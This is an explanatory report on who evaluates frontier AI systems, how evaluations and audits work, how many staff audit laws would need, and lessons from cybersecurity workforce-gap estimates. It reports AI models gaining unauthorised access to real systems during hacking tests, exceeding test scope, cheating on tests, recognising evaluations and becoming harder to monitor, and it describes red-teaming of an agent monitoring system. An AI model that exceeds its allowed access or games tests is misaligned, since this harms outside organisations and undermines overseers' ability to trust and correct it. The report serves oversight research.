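# Where the expertise to evaluate frontier AI systems will come from

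## What evaluating a frontier AI system involves and who does it

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and software around it. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. Evaluating such a system means running planned tests or investigations of what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards keep it from doing. An evaluator is a person or organisation that designs, runs or interprets those tests. AI companies employ their own evaluators, and the laws and company commitments of 2026 also call for outside ones.

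AI evaluation is a young field. In September 2026, the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit of an AI company should contain. Even so, most evaluations follow much the same steps, and few people are good at all of them.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People in the field use these three words loosely, but they describe different jobs. Evaluation is the broadest. In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests (METR, 2026).

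In red teaming, the tester tries to make a system fail or cause harm. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps). They found several new vulnerabilities.

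An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. It may include evaluations of the model, but it also covers the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a company's information security, the AI systems it uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions, all with deep access to non-public information.

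METR did a light version of this in October 2026. Anthropic publishes long documents arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked one part of it for METR, the argument that misalignment (a model's pursuit of ends its developer did not intend) was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

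These jobs make different demands. A red-teamer needs to find only one working attack to succeed. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something must have tried hard enough for the model's failure to be good evidence of that, and an auditor must often judge whether someone else tried hard enough.

### The steps of an evaluation

Someone first has to decide which risks to look for. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. This decision takes threat modelling, which means tracing how something a model can do could lead to actual harm, and it requires people who know the harm at first hand, such as virologists or security engineers. Without them, a team can run excellent tests for the wrong risk. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation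 and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. For example, testing a public chatbot gives little information about the agents a company uses on its own code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of such internal agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In the October review, one of Anthropic's formal claims was that its threat modelling was sufficient. No experiment can settle that claim, so the reviewers had to ask what was missing from the list of risks.

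The next step is designing tasks, which requires software engineers to work with people who know the subject. Tasks can be too easy. METR's 38 tasks were meant to give a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but they failed to, and METR concluded that it would have to build more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that tasks can also be too tidy. It criticizes METR's earlier research on long software tasks, where no model then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are old now, but the objection is to the design, because a model's results on clean, well-specified problems may overstate how well it would do ordinary work.

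A badly built test can also do damage outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the practice. Whoever builds the environment for a hacking test therefore needs to be a competent security engineer.

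Once the tasks are built, the evaluators have to get the model's best performance on them, which the field calls elicitation. They write and rewrite instructions, give the model suitable tools, and let it run long enough. This is a craft, and an unskilled team gets a low score and blames the model for the weakness of its own setup. Evaluators need access as much as skill. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. AISI ran its hacking tests with the usual cyber safeguards off, because when a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it.

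A worse possibility is that the model itself holds back. Anthropic's first claim in the misalignment section is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. Krywko also reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who sees only these more cautious answers may not be measuring the behavior the public will encounter.

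A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Completing 60% of a set of tasks is alarming if experts complete 20%, but not if they complete 95%. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends entirely on this comparison because it expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long skilled people take. Making the comparison requires someone who can recruit real experts, give them fair conditions, and handle the statistics of small samples. If the experts do not know the codebase, or lack tools that the model has, the model looks better than it is. More capable models also have to be compared on longer tasks, which take more expert time. Three experts attempting each of 38 week-long tasks would take 114 weeks of skilled labour, and METR's open question about Mythos 5 concerned research projects that last several weeks.

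Someone then grades the results. Where a program can check the answer, an engineer writes the check and has to anticipate cheating, because an agent may pass by altering the test or by finding the answer in a stray file. Open-ended work is harder to grade. One of the tasks METR gave Mythos 5.1 requires an agent to do research and write it up, and no short script can distinguish a good report from one that is only plausible. METR also gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first, mistakes that a grader who had never done research could easily have missed.

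A final score leaves out most of what happened, so evaluators also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. This takes patience and a good sense of what normal behaviour looks like, and readers can miss serious incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those in its hacking tests and found three. The AI agent that carried out the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, and Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read the flagged transcripts.

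The records may be getting less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Transluce's director, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was asking, and that newer ones no longer do.

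### Interpreting the evidence

Somebody must then decide what to conclude from the resulting scores, grades and transcripts. METR's October review was almost entirely this kind of work. Anthropic had set out its case on misalignment as eight claims. The case divides misalignment into known and unknown, and divides the unknown into pervasive misalignment, which is present wherever the model works, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. For each kind, it argues that the problem is improbable, that the expected harm is low, or that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. The remaining claims cover capabilities, the threat modelling, and the chance that someone had deliberately engineered misalignment.

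The reviewers had to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to support Anthropic's conclusions. For example, Anthropic argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they fail independently. If a model can recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models could be misleading. To assess this, a reviewer needs to know how developers train models and how to analyse an argument, and few people have both skills.

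Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

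Part of the doubt came from Anthropic's monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The basis of the verdict also matters, because if models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is no evidence that the monitoring or the alignment tests would catch a model strong enough to try. METR (2026) had raised a related worry in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Its main doubt was that models might know when they are being evaluated, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

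Two other METR reviews reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February argument about the automation of research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A less expert reader might have checked only that the conclusions sounded reasonable.

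### Reporting

The last step, reporting the findings, also takes skill, because evaluators have to write for people who cannot see the evidence, under terms that the developer helped to set. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on far more confidential material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep it from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor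 Anthropic's were sure which was right.

So the writer needs to know what the contract allows them to publish, and how to indicate that evidence was withheld without revealing it. A writer who lacks that skill either gives the public a verdict without the evidence behind it, or discloses confidential information and loses access next time. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a sound finding can mislead within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want reports to include the conditions under which each finding holds.

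### Who does the work

Four kinds of organisation evaluate frontier AI systems. Developers have their own teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Nonprofits such as METR work from outside and, more recently, also inside developers, as embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Government institutes such as AISI evaluate these systems too. Commercial evaluators include the AI Underwriting Company, which tests AI agents and sells insurance against their failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including two from that company.

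A country can take part in an evaluation without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who had a say in the design but lacked control of the computing, funding and model access were at most partly independent. A country could train many good task designers and still depend on others to produce results.

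An evaluation organisation also needs staff who do not evaluate models, such as security specialists. METR, for example, holds material that thieves want: the output of unreleased models, hidden reasoning and, most sensitive of all, company secrets such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents. METR (2026) describes two security incidents, both of which it calls near-misses.

In March 2026 a METR researcher, who had no access to the sensitive material, was running agents on a personal rented server. An AI had written the server's app from loose instructions, a practice called "vibe-coding", and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. The server was exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked an agent there for its key to a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because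 its evaluations use so much computing that strange errors had come to seem normal. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft.

The second case, in May, came closer to exposing sensitive data. Hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems with AI agents and tried to phish its staff. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, which held some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. After the first warning of the attack, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the extent of the attack. It saw no sign that the attackers had reached any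 non-public data.

METR has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, and bought more help from Calif, an outside security firm. It also needed engineers to separate its public systems from its internal ones and set alarms for unusual use of its keys. Evaluation also involves lawyers. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team should mirror the developer's team role for role, because a role with no counterpart on the audit side goes unaudited, which implies that a small group of brilliant testers is far from enough.

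### Where more capacity could come from

People discussing how to find such staff use three terms. Certification is a certifying body's statement that a person has met its requirements, usually by passing an exam. Accreditation is a higher body's statement that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. Licensing is a government's permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids.

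Evaluation capacity can grow from four sources. Credentials such as certification may help a regulator or an AI company identify skilled evaluators, and may draw others into the field, though they add no skill by themselves. Training turns students and engineers from related fields into evaluators. Borrowing brings in people from AI companies, consultancies and other professions who already know part of the job, but who also bring any loyalties they have. Automation gives some of the steps to AI systems, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Somebody then has to find out how much the automated evaluator missed.

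## How many evaluators are needed and how many there are

Illinois is the only US state so far that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, and those audits start in 2028. Most of the other measures of 2026 either license auditors without requiring developers to hire them or rely on voluntary promises. The number of evaluators needed therefore depends on which bills pass and how often each would require an outside evaluation.

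### Duties to be audited and schemes that license auditors

Several of these measures concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies outside the developer that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sorts the American measures into enacted and proposed. One of the enacted measures, Illinois's SB 315, became law in July and requires "large frontier AI developers" to have an independent audit every year from 2028. These audits are fairly light. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), they measure a company against its own promises, which suggests that an auditor could pass a company without judging whether those promises are good enough.

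California started by setting rules for auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an organisation as an IVO if it shows that it has expertise, independence and documented methods, but nobody is required to hire it. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition advised lawmakers on these measures.) Such a ban shrinks the pool of auditors at first, unless official standing attracts people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

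Under a pilot scheme, Connecticut may choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, though the Transparency Coalition expects a bill to follow in early 2027.

The commitments due soonest are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that had signed its AI accord in September. Each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet this commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, before any auditing is done.

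The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it oblige developers to undergo assessment? | Timing | Source |
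|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes | Every year from 2028 | Kalkar and colleagues |
| California SB 813 | Law | No, it designates IVOs | Designation by 2028 | Kalkar and colleagues |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No, it registers auditors | Registration by 2029 | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | No, it runs a pilot | Began with the May 2026 act | Kalkar and colleagues |
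| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Stan |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories accept outside testing, with exceptions | Follows the model, not the calendar | The Code |
| Massachusetts Mass Wins Act | Bill, in conference in mid-November | Yes | Audit every year, risk evaluation about every four months | Irwin |
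| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | Every six months | Kalkar and colleagues |

The two bills at the foot of the table would create much more work than the laws above them. The Massachusetts bill would send assessors into each company about four times a year, once to check compliance and three times to evaluate catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act would have them judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, which is harder than checking that a company did what it said. Irwin thinks that bill is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January, when its sponsors would have to start again. Two other members of the House, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told her they were working on a bill that includes IVOs.

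Legislators have also dropped audit requirements at a late stage. New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to hire an outside auditor, but legislators removed that provision before the governor signed the bill. The same could happen elsewhere, which is a risk for anyone thinking of founding an audit firm or leaving a good job to join one.

### The evaluators available

The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the state's law describes "a profession that does not exist". That is roughly right if a profession means licensed firms with a common standard, but a few people already do much of the work.

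METR, the best-known outside evaluator, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Not all 35 test models. In October, six METR staff received employee-like access at Anthropic, so one client now draws on about a sixth of that headcount. METR also does its own research, on questions such as whether AI tools make software engineers faster.

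The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, is smaller. At its launch in January, it wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI designs standards for audits, so its staff add expertise but few people to do the testing.

Twelve organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the same names recur on its members' boards and staff pages. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman objects to the overlap because of independence, but it also affects a head count, because twelve organisations that share people and funders have fewer than twelve separate pools of talent.

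Government bodies are larger. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 people, including lawyers and policy specialists. Neither was set up to carry out Illinois's audits. All this suggests that a few hundred people work in the field outside the AI companies, and that many of them do not test models.

Pay gives some idea of how hard employers compete for evaluators. In August, METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. It later advertised a cyberforensics job, investigating incidents, at $402,048 to $578,583. AVERI's total budget, including costs other than pay, works out at about $464,000 per person per year.

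### A staffing estimate

A simple formula turns audit duties into a number of people. An engagement here means one assignment at one company.

staff needed = (developers × engagements a year × people per engagement × weeks per engagement) ÷ working weeks in a year

If six developers each undergo four engagements a year, and each engagement takes ten people six weeks, the work totals 1,440 person-weeks. That requires about 31 full-time staff, each working 46 weeks a year. Six is the number of companies in the White House accord, and four a year is roughly the Massachusetts schedule. The ten people and six weeks are illustrative, and no law sets either figure.

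| Case | Developers | Engagements a year | People | Weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 31 |
| One audit a year, as in Illinois | 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Two a year, as in the FRONTIER AI Act | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Twice as many developers | 12 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 63 |
| Engagements of three months | 6 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 68 |
| Twelve developers, three months each | 12 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 136 |

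Even the number of people in the last row is modest. By comparison, estimates of the cybersecurity workforce gap run to millions. Eight people could do the Illinois audits if they had only six developers to cover and the work were as light as it sounds.

The length of an engagement is the hardest input to estimate. Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels, with higher levels providing more confidence. As *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises them, a first-level audit lasts a few weeks and uses limited non-public information. The second takes months and includes staff interviews, and the third takes years, with access to nearly everything inside the company. The fourth is meant to detect whether a developer is deceiving its auditors. A six-week audit would therefore fall near the bottom of the scale.

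Recent engagements have been much smaller than sixty person-weeks. In a project that METR published in March, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating how it happened and produced a 91-page report, according to Platformer. That is less than four person-weeks, not counting any further time spent writing. Both jobs were narrow, though, and an auditor covering a whole company would have to examine more than one monitoring system or one incident.

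The formula also leaves out the time evaluators need to build tasks, improve their methods and learn how new models behave. If this work takes up half of each evaluator's year, the starting case needs 63 people instead of 31.

The formula spreads the work evenly over the year, but deadlines can concentrate it. If all six developers wanted their ten-person audit in the same six weeks, they would need 60 people at once. Short access periods have a similar effect. Fitting one audit's 60 person-weeks into the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1 would take 30 people, which is nearly all of METR. The annual total would stay the same, but few organisations could assemble a team that large.

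If each of the six companies had six outside evaluators working inside it all year, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, that would take 36 people. METR employed 35 in August.

The ten people in a team are also not interchangeable. In Chiodo's view, an audit team should match the developer's team role for role, so a surplus of good programmers can't make up for a missing virologist. Suppose two of the ten must be able to judge a developer's whole argument about risk. The starting case then needs only about six such people, but if the field has three, half the audits will be understaffed however many other people it hires.

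Kalkar and colleagues would add to the work by having IVOs assess particular uses of AI as well as frontier models, because a model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined, so a new version would need a new review. Under that scheme, the first number in the formula would include every organisation with a risky enough use and the second would rise with every significant update, so both would probably grow beyond single figures.

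### Whether people are the main limit

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but that a shortage of talented people holds it back. She said it would ideally be many times its present size. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of the skills an IVO needs, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

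These people recruit or train evaluators, so they see the shortage first-hand but also have reason to stress it. Money seems to be a lesser problem. At AVERI's cost per person, the 31 staff of the starting case would cost about $14.5 million a year, a small sum for six companies of this size to share. But AVERI had raised only $7.5 million of its $13 million when it launched, so METR's success with donors may not extend to newer organisations.

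Chris Painter, METR's president, was more hopeful when he spoke to Business Insider. METR pays salaries close to those at AI companies but cannot offer shares, and he thought more of those companies' staff might join if clear rules were in place. He expected the field to grow very quickly whether the rules came from government or from the industry. If he is right, many of the missing evaluators already work for the developers, and few will leave for METR's pay while the future of the job is uncertain. The audit bills seem to need more evaluators than are available, but by setting clear rules they could also help to attract them.

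Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, calls ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but doesn't think the challenge is insurmountable, given "a strong, concerted effort". Jacobs and Beyer's bill would have the government do some of the work until enough IVOs exist.

Other evaluators complain more about working conditions than about staff numbers. In July 2026, testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting much less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped their usage, so they reached the limit before finishing a thorough evaluation. More staff would not have helped much, because a capped connection allows about the same number of tests whether three people or ten are using it.

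Computing is expensive as well. The Hugging Face investigators used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. This took roughly $400,000 worth of credits (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). At AVERI's rate, three people's time for six days costs about $36,000. Even if each of them spent another month on the report, the computing would have cost more than twice as much as the people. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise their usage limit, which went from 40 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. If OpenAI had refused, a larger team could have read more of the transcripts by hand, but nowhere near all of them.

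Some tests need materials that are hard to buy responsibly. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes most of these complaints to the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem". If he is right, a law could fairly directly give evaluators more time and access. Illinois's act already includes rules on access for its audits, and the Massachusetts bill would give IVOs access to models before release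 and the power to question the company. Chiodo would want that power to include questioning the company's staff. He told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Interviews also take up the time of evaluators who know what to ask.

A right of access would help less with the difficulty of the measurements themselves. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), had eleven contributors and warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Chan adds that models have begun to cheat more and to notice when someone is testing them. Recruits who run the existing tests more often will not make the results more reliable. Researchers who can invent better tests would help, but they are probably rarer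 than people who can run the current ones.

So the main limit varies with the job. In a pre-release test that lasts a few days on a capped connection, access is a tighter limit than staffing. For the yearly Illinois audits, the law gives auditors access and the estimates above call for only a handful of people, so the difficulty is more likely to be finding the few who can lead a team. The Massachusetts bill would give assessors a right of access and a great deal to examine, so Barnes and Frazier's warning applies most strongly there. Irwin reports that training people for the work may take longer than many realise. A newcomer who starts learning in January 2027 has a year before the first Illinois audit year begins.

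## What the cybersecurity workforce shortage shows

Cybersecurity employers have complained of a shortage of skilled people for more than a decade, and several organisations have tried to measure it. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, listed four published estimates of the worldwide shortage, from 2.8 million to 4.8 million, and concluded that nobody knows the exact number "but there are a lot of openings". This conclusion is shakier than it sounds, because the largest of the four figures doesn't count openings.

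### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

The 4.8 million figure comes from ISC2, a nonprofit association of cybersecurity professionals that also sells certifications. *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* (Bradbury, 2024) reports that ISC2 began its annual workforce study in 2004 and began estimating a "workforce gap" in 2018. The gap is an estimate of the number of people needed minus the number employed. For the 2024 edition, ISC2 surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers and relied on them to judge how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure.

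ISC2 (2024) used a survey to estimate the size of the cybersecurity workforce, starting with the United States. It took the number of cybersecurity staff that respondents reported at organisations of each size and scaled it up using official counts of American businesses. It combined the result with government figures for related jobs and projections from its own earlier estimates. The American estimate then became the baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable figures of their own, so any error in it would have affected their estimates too.

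ISC2 built the gap in a similar way, from this formula:

workforce gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose the organisations in a small country employ 100 security staff and would like 160. If 30 people enter the field that year and 10 leave, the gap is 60 minus 20, or 40 people, even if no employer has advertised those 40 jobs or set aside money for them. ISC2, in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), warned that the gap "is not an estimate of current job openings". It includes shortages like the one a security manager at a large e-commerce company described to Bradbury. His team came up short of staff every time it measured, he said, and his company accepted this, but "there's no funding for it, no opening for positions, and no intent".

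ISC2 estimated that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity in 2024, 0.1% more than the year before. The estimated shortage of workers grew by 19% to 4,763,963 (Government Technology, *Government Implications from the ISC2 2024 Cyber Workforce Study*, 2024). ISC2 added the two numbers and concluded that the world needed 10.2 million cybersecurity workers, nearly twice as many as it had.

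ISC2's workforce and gap estimates cover different countries. ISC2 had no reliable workforce data for China and India, so it left both out of the workforce estimate but included them in the gap, where they account for 66% of the total. In the 18 countries included in both estimates, the gap is about 1.64 million people. Closing it would mean expanding the workforce by 30%, which is still a large increase but less than the doubling that the headline figures suggest.

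The British government's estimates for the same year are much lower. Its *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) put the British cybersecurity workforce at about 143,000 in 2024 and the gap at around 3,800, while ISC2 put them at 349,360 and 93,349. ISC2's workforce figure is more than twice the government's, but its gap is about 25 times as large. A broader definition of a cybersecurity job can explain some of this. The rest probably comes from how each defines the gap. The government measures the shortfall between the people the workforce needs and the people entering it. That shortfall had fallen from 14,100 after the boom that followed the pandemic, according to the government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025).

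### Winkler's criticism and ISC2's defence

Ira Winkler, a security executive, joined ISC2 before its best-known certification, the CISSP, had an exam. In a series of LinkedIn posts at the end of October 2024, he attacked the new figure and accused ISC2 of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" when people who had lost their jobs were often searching for six months to more than a year. He also pointed to ISC2's own survey, in which 25% of respondents had seen layoffs and 38% had seen hiring freezes. He asked, in effect, why anyone should recruit more people into a profession that had stopped growing.

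Andy Woolnough of ISC2 told Bradbury that the organisation didn't need to count jobs because others already did, and that it was trying to "keep the conversation on growth". Jon France, ISC2's chief information security officer, admitted that the number felt "a little jarring". He said the workforce had stagnated for the first time since ISC2 began estimating the gap, while the need kept growing.

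ISC2's country figures suggest a less flattering explanation, at least in three large markets. The last column of the table below shows the change from 2023 to 2024 in the workforce plus the gap, the same sum ISC2 used to get its 10.2 million.

| Country | Employed, 2023 | Employed, 2024 | Gap, 2023 | Gap, 2024 | Change in total need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 367,300 | 349,360 | 73,439 | 93,349 | +1,970 |
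| Germany | 455,951 | 439,243 | 104,660 | 120,348 | −1,020 |
| United States | 1,338,507 | 1,298,804 | 482,985 | 504,307 | −18,381 |

In Britain and Germany the total need for staff hardly changed, and in the United States it fell by 1%. The gap grew in all three because employers had fewer people. This is hard to reconcile with ISC2's view that new financial regulation had helped to raise demand in Britain and Germany. If a company that needs 14 security staff and has ten lays off two, its gap grows from four to six, so layoffs can increase the reported shortage even when employers need no more people than before.

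ISC2 is right that an organisation can need people it refuses to hire, and it labelled the number correctly. But people do misread it, as Winkler says, and even specialists make this mistake. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which a contractor wrote for the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists ISC2's figure for the 2023 US gap under "unfilled positions".

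Some critics also suspect ISC2's motives. Jonathan Care, a former research director at the consultancy Gartner, told Bradbury that the gap implies the problem is too few people "with the appropriate industry badge". ISC2 sells certifications, so a big gap helps its business. ISC2 (2025) counts more than 265,000 certified members and associates, and when it released the 2024 figures it advised professionals to pursue certifications. But its 2021 study reported that the gap had shrunk for the second year running, from 3.12 million to 2.72 million, according to Security Magazine. ISC2 would probably not have reported this if it cared only about producing a frightening number.

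### Why ISC2 stopped publishing the gap

ISC2's 2025 study, its largest so far with 16,029 respondents, does not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2 (2025) explained that it had switched to more specific measures because respondents in both 2024 and 2025 ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people.

Fewer respondents thought their teams were short of people. The share who said their team was the right size rose from 30% to 34%, and another 4% thought it was too big. But 59% reported a critical or significant need for skills, up from 44% in 2024. AI was the skill they lacked most often (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). ISC2 also reports that 95% of respondents had at least one skills need, but that figure is of little use because few people in technical jobs would say their team lacks nothing.

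Respondents often cited a lack of money. A third said their organisation didn't have the budget to staff its team adequately, and 29% said it couldn't afford people with the right skills. Respondents reported budget cuts (36%), hiring freezes (39%) and layoffs (24%) at rates within a percentage point of the year before. When ISC2 asked what caused the skills needs, 30% said they couldn't find suitable people, and 29% said they had no budget to hire enough of them. Another 10% could find the people but couldn't afford them.

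A seller of certifications benefits about as much from a shortage of skills as from a shortage of people, so the change does not remove the conflict of interest. It does make the results more useful, because an employer can respond to a missing skill by training existing staff. ISC2 still heard from very few people trying to enter the field, since only 3% of respondents were out of work and only 5% held entry-level or junior posts.

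### Three meanings of shortage

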